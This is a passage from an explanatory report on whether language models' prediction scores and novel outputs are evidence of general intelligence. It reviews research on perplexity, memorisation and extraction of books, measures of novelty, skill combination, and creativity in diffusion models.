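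However, across the nine shrunken models whose perplexity Singh and colleagues measured, the increase in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the loss of definitions, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Perplexity was a good guide to which models were more damaged overall, but not to how many definitions a particular model had lost.

### Predictable text and good text

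A low perplexity also doesn't guarantee that a model produces good output. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that, for complex data such as images, the probability a model assigns to real examples is largely independent of the visual quality of its samples.

The reasoning behind Solomonoff's mixture shows how this can happen. A program could use a good image model 1% of the time and produce random noise the other 99%. It would give every real photograph at least a hundredth of the probability the good model gives it, so it would need at most 6.6 extra bits per photograph. If the good model needs 9,000 bits, the difference is less than 0.1%, even though 99% of the program's pictures are noise. Conversely, a program that only prints photographs stored from its training data makes perfect pictures but gives every new photograph zero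 probability.

A model can also get the proportions of its output badly wrong with little effect on its score. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) attributes this point to Theis and colleagues. If half the pictures in a collection show cats and half show dogs, a model that draws cats 99% of the time needs only about 2.3 extra bits on average to encode each picture.

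The noise program's method would also work for text, raising the score of a 1,000-token document by less than 0.007 bits per token. Real language models don't behave like that program. But some researchers also use perplexity to evaluate a model's output, by having a second model score the text. A low perplexity then means only that the second model assigns the text a high probability.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity as a measure of fluency on models they had pushed towards particular topics, such as carrots. They compared 48 combinations of model and method, and used a large language model to rate fluency after checking that its ratings agreed reasonably well with their own. The rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot"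 over and over, which has a low perplexity because it is easy to predict, while an original comparison between rustling fabric and a sock sliding across a drawer had a higher perplexity. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was a much better guide to fluency, with a correlation of 0.81.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, found the same problem in diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill in many tokens at once. Text from DiDi-Instruct had a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than text from an older model, MDLM. But a language model used as a judge rated MDLM's text higher in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other, and rated its outputs more varied in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated passages of sensible sentences. Each comparison used only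 40 texts per model.

A low perplexity can't establish that a model's output is good, let alone original, because mistakes and surprising but apt phrases both raise perplexity.

### Better answers, worse predictions

A base model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Reward-based post-training then makes high-reward answers more probable, whether or not people often write them. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes this as a mismatch, because the pretraining loss applies to single tokens, while evaluations and rewards usually apply to whole outputs.

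Suppose that 40% of the people who answer a question online get it right, and the other 60% all make the same mistake. A model that predicts their answers perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and needs an average of 0.97 bits to encode a person's answer. Post-training then raises the probability of the right answer to 0.99. The model now almost always answers correctly, but it compresses people's answers less well, needing an average of 3.99 bits for each.

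In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, which are now several generations old, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is a kind of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. The post-trained versions consistently had higher perplexity on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and conversations with assistants. They predicted less well even on the conversations, which resembled their post-training data. They were still behind after both versions received further training on the same kinds of text, so the loss of predictive ability was not easy to reverse. Li and colleagues measured only this loss and relied on earlier evaluations for the improvement in the models' answers.

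This is partly because post-training made the models' own text much more predictable to them. When continuing its own text, a post-trained model gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. Li and colleagues also generated 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. In the post-trained models' answers to a prompt, the most common run of ten consecutive words or tokens appeared in 60 of the 100 on average. These repeated phrases often came in the same order, like the headings of an outline.

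Li and colleagues suggest that this helps a model write long, coherent answers, because a writer can plan ahead only if it can rely on what it will do later. A model predicting other people's text instead has to allow for everything they might write. Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size must make some trade-off between the two, but their experiments, which cover only two families of models and one kind of post-training, don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable.

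Amin and colleagues found a related trade-off when they made MDLM favor likely tokens even more, without retraining it. This made its predictions of real text worse in all 15 combinations of model version and number of generation steps. But for the public version of MDLM, all five judges rated the generated text more highly at each of the four step counts they compared. MDLM chooses several tokens at once without checking them against each other, so it might fill two blanks with "New" and "Angeles". Favoring likely tokens makes such mismatches rarer, but this explanation doesn't apply to models that write one token at a time.

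These results support Huang and colleagues' decision to test only base models. People mostly use post-trained models, and a higher perplexity doesn't mean that such a model is less capable. The abilities it gained from reward-based training may not affect its compression score, or may even make the score worse.

### People against small models

People are the clearest case of general intelligence without a good compression score. The 80% success rate in Shannon's guessing game was for single characters, whereas language models predict whole tokens, which are harder to guess. Someone with an independent 80% chance of guessing each character would get a four-character token right only about 41% of the time, and the first letter of a word is usually harder to guess than the rest.

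Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people and models on the same web text. Sixty participants guessed passages one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, did better than every participant.

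Counting correct guesses ignores how sure the guesser was, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated people's perplexity. Because nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, 54 participants instead saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one from the small version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They rated how likely one token was compared with the other by choosing one of 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%. The researchers used these answers to estimate the probability that people would give the real token. People's estimated perplexity was higher than the model's.

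This estimate is less reliable than the first result. Some participants found the scoring system hard to understand, and people are often bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty. The participants' high perplexity may partly reflect these problems rather than a weaker grasp of language.

Shlegeris and colleagues point out that writing coherent text requires finding only one reasonable continuation, while predicting text requires judging all the plausible ones. A good predictor also needs to know many names and facts, as well as details of style that hardly affect whether a text makes sense. This explains how people can write much better than GPT-2 and still predict worse.

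GPT-Neo-125M predicts text better than people do, but nobody thinks it has general intelligence, so beating people at prediction doesn't show general intelligence. If people have general intelligence, it doesn't require a better score than GPT-Neo-125M's either. A human-level score is therefore very weak evidence. A much better score might be stronger evidence, but comparison with people can't show how much better it would need to be, because people don't score that well.

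An obvious objection is that the participants were new to the task. GPT-Neo had adjusted its parameters after billions of predictions, while most participants made no more than a few hundred guesses. Participants also had to guess tokens, which can be odd fragments of words. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were complete words, though they aren't sure that unfamiliar tokens were the reason. By Chollet's standard, the comparison is unfair to people because it ignores how much practice each side has had.

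Some evidence suggests that people would not improve quickly with practice. Seven participants made more than 500 guesses each, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. People also have a lifetime of experience with language, though they rarely have to guess the next word aloud. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues in which 50 people predicted words in a podcast transcript with a combined accuracy of 28%, compared with 36% for GPT-2. But 500 guesses is far less practice than a model gets, so nobody knows how well a person could do after years of training.

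The objection therefore casts doubt on any claim that people can't learn to predict text as well as a small model. It doesn't show that general intelligence requires a good score, because the participants had general intelligence before they practised.

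## How can one tell whether an output is new?

The argument from novel outputs depends on the outputs being new, and an output can be new in some respects but not others. Suppose a model's training data contains the question "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9. How many are left?" The table gives examples of novelty at four levels.

| Level | An output is new at this level if no source has | Example |
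|---|---|---|
| Wording | the same run of words | "After selling 9 of his 17 sheep, how many does the farmer still have?" |
| Close paraphrase | the same content in other words | "A library owns 240 books and lends out 35. How many remain?" |
| Structure | the same arrangement of steps | "A farmer sells 9 of his 17 sheep, and half of the rest have twins. How many sheep are there now?" |
| Idea | the same underlying thought | The first use of negative numbers to represent debts |

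The library question has a different subject, but answering it still means subtracting one number from another, so its structure is old. A new idea can also be expressed in familiar words. Even a groundbreaking physics paper contains many phrases from earlier papers.

### New to the model or new to the world

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate new and valuable ideas, and distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, and historically new if no one has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Although Shakespeare wrote this first, the girl still deserves credit for imagination. She would deserve less if an adult had just encouraged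 her to find comparisons and mentioned knitting.

A language model's closest equivalent to what the girl has read and heard is its training data, plus its prompt and any documents it has retrieved. An output that appears in none of these is new to the model, even if it appears in a book the model never processed. An output is new to the world only if it has never appeared anywhere before. Boden includes "so far as we know" in her definition of historical novelty because a search can find an earlier source but can't prove that none exists.

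When judging general intelligence, it matters more that an output is new to the model than that it is new to the world, because a proof is weaker evidence if the model could have recalled it from its training data. People who want to use the result care more about whether it is new to the world. Neither kind of novelty shows how the model produced the output. Ventura notes in *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity* that an early method of judging creative programs by their products ignores the process.

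### Why new wording is cheap

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, sequences of ten tokens. A training corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains at most 10¹³ of these sequences, because each starts at a different token. A program that picked tokens at random would therefore almost always produce a new sequence, but the sequence would be gibberish.

Far fewer sequences are plausible. Llama 3.3 70B's score of 2.56 nats per token on Reddit stories corresponds to a perplexity of about 13. The table's estimate of the number of plausible ways to continue a given story is therefore based on 13 equally likely choices for each token.

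| Length in tokens | All possible sequences | Plausible continuations of one story | Most that the corpus can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁴⁷ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |
| 20 | 10⁹⁴ | 10²² | 10¹³ |
| 50 | 10²³⁵ | 10⁵⁶ | 10¹³ |

Requiring a ten-token continuation to be plausible reduces the number of possibilities by a factor of about 10³⁶. That leaves fewer plausible continuations than places in the corpus, so counting alone is no longer enough to show that a ten-token sequence is probably new. At 20 tokens, counting is enough again, because even if the whole corpus consisted of continuations of this one story, it could contain only about one in two billion of the plausible ones. These are rough estimates, because some continuations are much more likely than others and real text contains many stock phrases.

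A fluent paragraph nearly always has new wording, even if the system that wrote it lacks general intelligence. Once an observer knows that a system writes fluently, new wording is therefore almost no further evidence of general intelligence. Boden similarly argued that a computer can combine familiar concepts in new ways "until kingdom come", but that it is hard to make many of the combinations interesting.

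### Measuring overlap with existing text

The simplest measure of new wording is the share of a text's n-grams, or runs of n words, that don't occur in a reference corpus. The result depends heavily on n, since almost any three-word phrase has occurred before and almost no 50-word passage has. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combined many lengths into a score called the Creativity Index. For each minimum length, they calculated the share of a text's words outside any matching run of at least that length, then added up these shares.

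Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence occur together in the corpus, and no other run of five or more words matches. If a match must be at least five or six words long, the last four words are unmatched, which is 40% of the sentence. If it must be at least seven or eight words long, the whole sentence is unmatched. Adding the shares for these four minimum lengths gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.8, out of a possible 4.

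Lu and colleagues compared published novels, poems and famous speeches with texts by five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. Developers have since replaced all five. The researchers scored the texts against 900 million web documents. When scoring a human text, they excluded documents that copied or quoted it. The human writers' average score was 52.2% higher than the models' for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference.

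The gap for novels grew to 102.5% when Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases, which they found by comparing word meanings. The models' matches were also more concentrated in a small set of web documents. Matching runs of at least five words from the 50 documents that overlapped most with each text covered about 67% of the words in machine-written texts and 43% in human ones.

Post-training from human feedback lowered the models' scores by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when paraphrases counted too. Lu and colleagues suspect that models learn a style people prefer. That would be consistent with the stock phrases Li and colleagues found in post-trained models' answers.

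These results show that the models relied on common phrasing more than accomplished writers do. Lu and colleagues chose high-quality human writing, so the results don't show how the models compare with most people. The index is also weak evidence of intelligence. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, but nobody would infer that its author has more general intelligence. A list of random words would get the highest possible score, because the index measures only how rare the wording is, not its value.

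### Tracing an output to its source

A reference corpus taken from the web only approximates what a model trained on. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so it can be searched directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to search all 4.6 trillion tokens for exact matches with a model's answer.

The tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a passage, the tool looks up where the passage would go in this list. Alphabetical order groups texts that begin the same way, as in a dictionary, so the text that shares the longest beginning with the passage must be next to that place. The tool repeats this search for each starting point in the answer, then shows users the longest and most unusual matches.

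OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool found the same phrase in hobbit fan fiction. OLMo also solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The tool found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, in OLMo's post-training data. But any student who solved the problem that way would write much the same line, so the match is weak evidence that OLMo copied the solution. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

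Exact matching can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming items such as variables. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, but each new name interrupts a match. A tool that always listed the true source first would score 100%. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method.

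Code is useful for studying structure because software can run two programs and compare their behaviour. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) uses such tests to find copied functions that look different from the original. In the same study, a version of OLMo 3 32B with additional training on a collection of Python functions completed 1.6% of them almost word for word, while a reference model without that training did so for 1.2%. A similar-looking function may therefore not be a copy. Programmers solve many small problems in nearly the same way, so a model can arrive at the usual solution without having seen a particular copy of it.

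### Memorised or merely predictable?

The same problem arises with ordinary text. A person who has never seen a particular recipe can still complete the phrase "preheat the oven to". Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much of a model's apparent memorisation is prediction of this kind. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of them, and for about 1.8% of comparable passages outside its training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction.

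They turned this comparison into a test for individual passages. The tester compares the probability the model gives a passage with the probabilities it gives N similar passages that it can't have seen. If k of these score at least as high, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). For example, if the passage scores higher than all 99 comparison passages, the p-value is 1/100, meaning an unseen passage of the same kind would do this at most 1% of the time.

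Without such a comparison, a test for memorisation can easily mislead. One earlier method searched for a short prompt that made a model produce a longer quotation, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. It found such a prompt in Llama 2 13B for a line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But Cooper and colleagues also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

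The test can show that a model memorised a passage, but a negative result doesn't show that the passage is new to the model, because another prompt might reveal the memory. A model can also retain text that it practically never repeats, and the stored information could still influence what it writes. When Cooper and colleagues compared whole books, the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave a 50-token passage had to reach only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ to count as evidence of memorisation.

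### How much can models reproduce?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from points at short intervals through each book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The table shows how much of two novels lay within passages that a model would reproduce in at least 1% of attempts.

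| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on a collection containing both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from that collection, but it had memorised a few books almost completely.

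Commercial models can reproduce books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from each of four commercial models released in 2025. In most of their experiments with copyrighted books, however, they recovered 10% or less.

The legal scholar Sag uses this unevenness in *The Fallacy of Compression* to criticise the comparison between a trained model and a compressed music file. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every recording, but nobody can reliably predict which works a language model will store word for word, although duplicates in the training data make storage more likely. Finding one memorised book therefore doesn't show that the model stored the others, or that its other outputs are copies.

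Also, these experiments measure how much of a book researchers can extract from a model when they try, not how original its ordinary output is. A model could store a whole novel and still write a different one, just as an actor who knows *Hamlet* by heart can write a new play.

### Old ideas in new words

While the studies of books and Wikipedia passages look for copied or nearly copied wording, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for copied methods. They asked 13 experts to examine 50 machine-written research proposals and papers on language technology. They had generated 36 of these with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, and the other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to demonstrate their systems.

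Four of those examples came from earlier research in which experts rated machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. When an expert reported serious copying, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the original paper to check the claim.

| Score | Meaning | Share of documents | Share confirmed by original authors |
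|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 18% | 14% |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | Decent similarity to earlier methods, without an exact match | 32% | 8% |
| 2 | Slight similarity, mostly new | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | Completely new | 4% | 0% |

Of the proposals, 24% had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, or 36% including claims that the original authors hadn't confirmed. Authors sometimes lowered a score, so confirmed claims also appear further down the table. One proposal, which earlier researchers had published as an example, described a "resonance graph" for estimating a model's uncertainty. It matched, step by step, an existing method that used a "weighted adjacency matrix" and whose authors agreed that the proposal had copied it.

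The comparison with the earlier ratings shows that even experts' impressions of novelty can be unreliable. But the 24% figure has no human baseline, because the experts didn't examine human-written proposals with the same suspicion. The instructions may also have encouraged them to exaggerate similarities, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by at least two points. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and may have missed sources.

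It's also unclear where the copied methods came from. The system that wrote the new proposals first retrieved relevant papers, and the sources may have been among them. If so, the copying would be little evidence of what the model had memorised, but the methods still wouldn't be new to it.

Software often failed to find the sources of copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and tested several ways of detecting them. GPT-4o recognised 89.0% of the copies when it was given the original paper, but 68.5% when it had to search for it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a research search tool, identified none of the 36 copies they were tested on. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new.

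### What closed training data leave unknown

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data. Outsiders can search the public web for an output, but a model may have trained on private documents or on web pages that have since disappeared. Most claims that a leading model's output was absent from its training data therefore remain unverified, even when they concern only the wording.

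Lu and colleagues' reference corpus lacked some of GPT-4's training data, which included private data and newer web pages. For GPT-4, they therefore replaced the corpus with text generated by three downloadable models, assuming that models with similar training data repeat similar phrases. Human novelists still scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. But text from different models may overlap because they learned a similar style, so the result doesn't show how much GPT-4 copied from its own training data.

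Problems written after a model's training data ends can help show whether its answers are new. The model can't have memorised their published solutions, provided that the developer reports the cutoff date correctly, no later training included the problems and the model can't look up the answers. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues checked their method the same way. Llama models showed no sign of having memorised four books published in 2025, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

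Those exceptions show the weakness of relying on dates, because a new document can contain old material. The researchers found another example in Microsoft's Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. It could still reproduce a few passages from one such book because they were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which appear on many websites. Similarly, a new competition problem may be an old one with different numbers. A recent date can rule out a memorised copy of that problem, but checking for older problems with the same structure is still necessary.

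Researchers can check more thoroughly when the training data are open. They can search all the data for a run of words, and they can train a second model without a suspected source to see whether it still produces the output. They can't search for an idea this way, because an idea has no fixed wording. Their findings also apply directly only to the open model they studied. A solution that the open model worked out may appear in a leading model's training data, and a leading model may be able to work out a solution that the open model could only copy.

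## Does producing something new and plausible require general intelligence?

Even when an output is clearly new to the model, something other than general intelligence may have produced it. People who credit general intelligence point to how many skills and subjects models can combine. Critics respond that much simpler systems also produce new things, and that some models fail simple questions about their own work.

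### Combining skills

Understanding even one sentence takes several skills. To understand "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to work out who "they" refers to, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal (2023) use this example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They argue that a model that gets better at predicting text must also get better at combining skills, including in combinations that its training data lacked.

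Arora and Goyal's argument starts from the avoidable loss, the part of a model's loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators a probability of 1/2 each needs one bit to encode an answer that people find obvious. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions like this closely follow its avoidable loss. According to measurements on the Chinchilla models, that loss falls by about half when the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

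Arora and Goyal also assume that each text requires a random selection from a long list of skills. A model that makes few mistakes overall must then have a fairly low failure rate on most skills. If the texts are joined in pairs, a larger model with half the avoidable loss makes a mistake somewhere in a joined text about as often as the smaller model does in a single text, but each joined text requires twice as many skills. They derive from this that the larger model is at least as good with pairs of skills as the smaller model is with single skills. After another tenfold increase in size, the same holds for groups of four skills.

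A list of 10,000 skills contains about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible groups of four. A training corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains 10¹¹ passages of 100 tokens. Even if every passage used eight skills, which make 70 groups of four, the corpus would cover less than 2% of the possible groups. A model that is competent with 10% of them must therefore have learned to handle many that were not in its training corpus.

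The theory assumes the fall in loss, so it doesn't explain how a model combines skills. It applies only to new texts from the same source as the training texts, and it concerns answering questions about a text, which may be easier than writing one.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could combine language skills in a short text. The researchers listed 101 skills, such as metaphor and self-serving bias, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. Software drew a topic and k skills at random, and a model had to write a sensible text about the topic that used all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. In GPT-4's text about duelling, a duellist boasts that victory is as certain as an object falling to the ground, and would blame any defeat on uneven terrain. The researchers tried the four-skill version themselves and needed more than seven minutes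 per text.

The table shows how often at least one of a model's three attempts earned full marks. These results are from the strictest version, which left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it. Developers have since replaced all three models.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
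| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 22% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen. In RedPajama, a public training corpus, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44% of sentences, the average frequency of a topic at no more than 0.22%, and the number of sentences at no more than 50 billion. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a given topic and five given skills is at most:

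0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

The corpus can therefore contain at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations. GPT-4 succeeded with 12% of them, so at least two fifths of its successes must have been new combinations. For six skills, the corpus can contain at most about 0.1% of the combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded with 8%.

The five-skill result is fragile. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, and if it was twice the size of RedPajama, GPT-4 could have seen every combination it got right. Skills may also occur together more often than chance would predict, as they do in a textbook on rhetoric, and Yu and colleagues tested only pairs of skills for independence. The six-skill result would hold even with an error of up to a factor of about 80. But only about a third of the 100 six-skill combinations would have contained no common skills, so the 8% success rate probably represents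 two or three successes. GPT-4 also graded its own texts, though its grades were closer to the average human grade than the human graders' grades were to one another.

Skill-Mix is good evidence that a model can do more than retrieve whole passages, but weaker evidence of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for on-the-spot reasoning, so if their grading is right, a system can combine familiar skills in new ways without being able to solve unfamiliar problems.

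### The argument from breadth

The best-known early argument from breadth is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. They tried an early version of GPT-4 on tasks that combined distant subjects. It wrote a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers in which every line rhymed, and a letter in which Mahatma Gandhi supported an electron's campaign for US president. It also drew a recognisable unicorn in TikZ, a language for diagrams, although this version couldn't process images. The researchers then altered the code, removed the horn, and asked GPT-4 to put it back. GPT-4 added a horn in the right place, which is hard to explain as recall of a stored drawing.

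Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of AGI. Their examples impressed many readers, but the researchers chose them, and outsiders couldn't test the same version of the model or search its training data.

Chen and colleagues' 2026 comment in *Nature* draws on much more evidence. According to Johnson, they require general intelligence to have both breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these. Johnson also mentions a 2025 experiment by other researchers at their university, in which participants in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

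A common objection to calling language models generally intelligent is that they don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that answers questions accurately would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, is unconvinced by this reply because general intelligence plausibly requires carrying knowledge from one area to another, forming new goals in new situations, and adapting while pursuing them. The oracle example shows that a system can be useful and knowledgeable without goals of its own, but whether that is enough for general intelligence depends on the definition.

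Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Capraro adds, in a post summarised in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), that quite different processes can produce the same output.

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that the known mechanism of language models is enough to explain what they do. Engineers designed the models to predict tokens, whereas nobody fully understands how human minds work. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that token prediction can't fully explain.

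No computer program could meet that standard, because its mechanism always accounts for everything it does. A complete account of the brain's neurons would explain human behaviour just as fully, and people would still be intelligent. "Token prediction" describes what training rewards and, as *Against LLM Reductionism* points out, leaves open how a trained model works inside. Vannacci's argument would be much stronger if somebody could predict a model's new outputs one by one from a simple mechanism, as researchers have done for some small image models.

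### How a small image model creates

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to estimate the originals. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with what would happen if a network did this perfectly. Given a noisy picture, the best possible estimate of the original is a weighted average of all the training images. The weight of image i is proportional to:

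exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and the training image (after scaling the image down to match), and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose there are only two training images, at squared distances of 10 and 12. The nearer image gets 73% of the weight when the noise variance is 1, and more than 99.99% when the variance is 0.1 and the distances are the same. Each step also moves the picture towards the nearer image, which increases that image's weight in the next step, until the picture is an exact copy of a training image.

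A perfect denoiser would therefore never produce anything new. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that real diffusion models are original only because they fall short of their training objective, and they try to explain why the resulting images still look sensible. They studied convolutional networks, which have two built-in limitations, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the network adjusts each pixel using only a patch of nearby pixels. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network can't treat a patch differently because of its position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under each limitation.

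| Limitation | What the best possible denoiser produces |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training images |
| Equivariance only | Training images shifted up, down or sideways |
| Locality only | Mosaics of patches from different images, each patch in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any image, in any position |

They also proved that in a finished mosaic, every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Their simplest example has just two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. A picture meets the condition if every pixel has the same colour as most of the patch around it, as in a picture made of horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick. A picture 32 pixels high can hold 16 two-pixel stripes, and colouring each one black or white gives 65,536 pictures, compared with the two that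 a perfect denoiser could produce.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two kinds of convolutional network trained on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They gave the same starting noise to a trained network and to their formula, then compared the resulting images. The median r², which would be 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96 in their main comparisons. The formula needed no training, but they set its patch size to match the trained networks. Patches were large at first and shrank to less than about five pixels across near the end of the generation process.

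The small patches also explain a familiar type of mistake. The networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula predicted the same errors. Late in the process, parts of a picture more than a few pixels apart develop separately, so the picture can end up with the wrong number of legs or sleeves.

These results are a better counterexample to the strong claim than Maudlin's lookup table, because the networks exist. They produce pictures far from their training data by matching patches, and nobody would credit them with general intelligence. But pictures of trousers with three legs are plausible only at a glance, so the networks are better evidence that a system can produce something new without general intelligence than that it can produce something both new and plausible.

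### From pictures to language

Part of this reasoning applies to language models. When a long passage occurs only once in the training data, a model can minimise its training loss by giving the next token a probability of 1, so a perfect predictor of the training data would copy the text that follows the passage. For a prompt that never occurs in the training data, the training loss doesn't specify a continuation, so what the model writes depends on its design and on how training shaped it. For both kinds of model, the interesting question is why the new outputs are sensible.

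Locality can't explain how language models produce new and plausible text, because attention lets them draw on any earlier token in the context when predicting the next one. A strictly local text generator would be like a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous four. Its phrases would sound natural, but the text would soon become incoherent. A language model can correctly use a variable in a program hundreds of lines after defining it, which combining short phrases doesn't explain.

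Kamb and Ganguli's results suggest how much attention matters. When they compared their formula with a diffusion model that had attention layers, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies training images. In the largest group of pictures, the model seemed to have made a recognisable object out of the patchwork that the formula predicted. The theory therefore accounts for much of the picture but misses much of what makes it recognisable. Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of attention to future research.

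Their work shows that we can, in principle, explain some of a language model's new outputs without assuming general intelligence. It doesn't provide such an explanation for a working program or a correct proof.

### Producing without understanding

We expect a person who writes a good summary of an article to be able to recognise a good summary and answer questions about the article. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tests whether this holds for models. Its hypothesis is that a model that matches a person at producing a kind of work will understand that kind of work less well than the person does.

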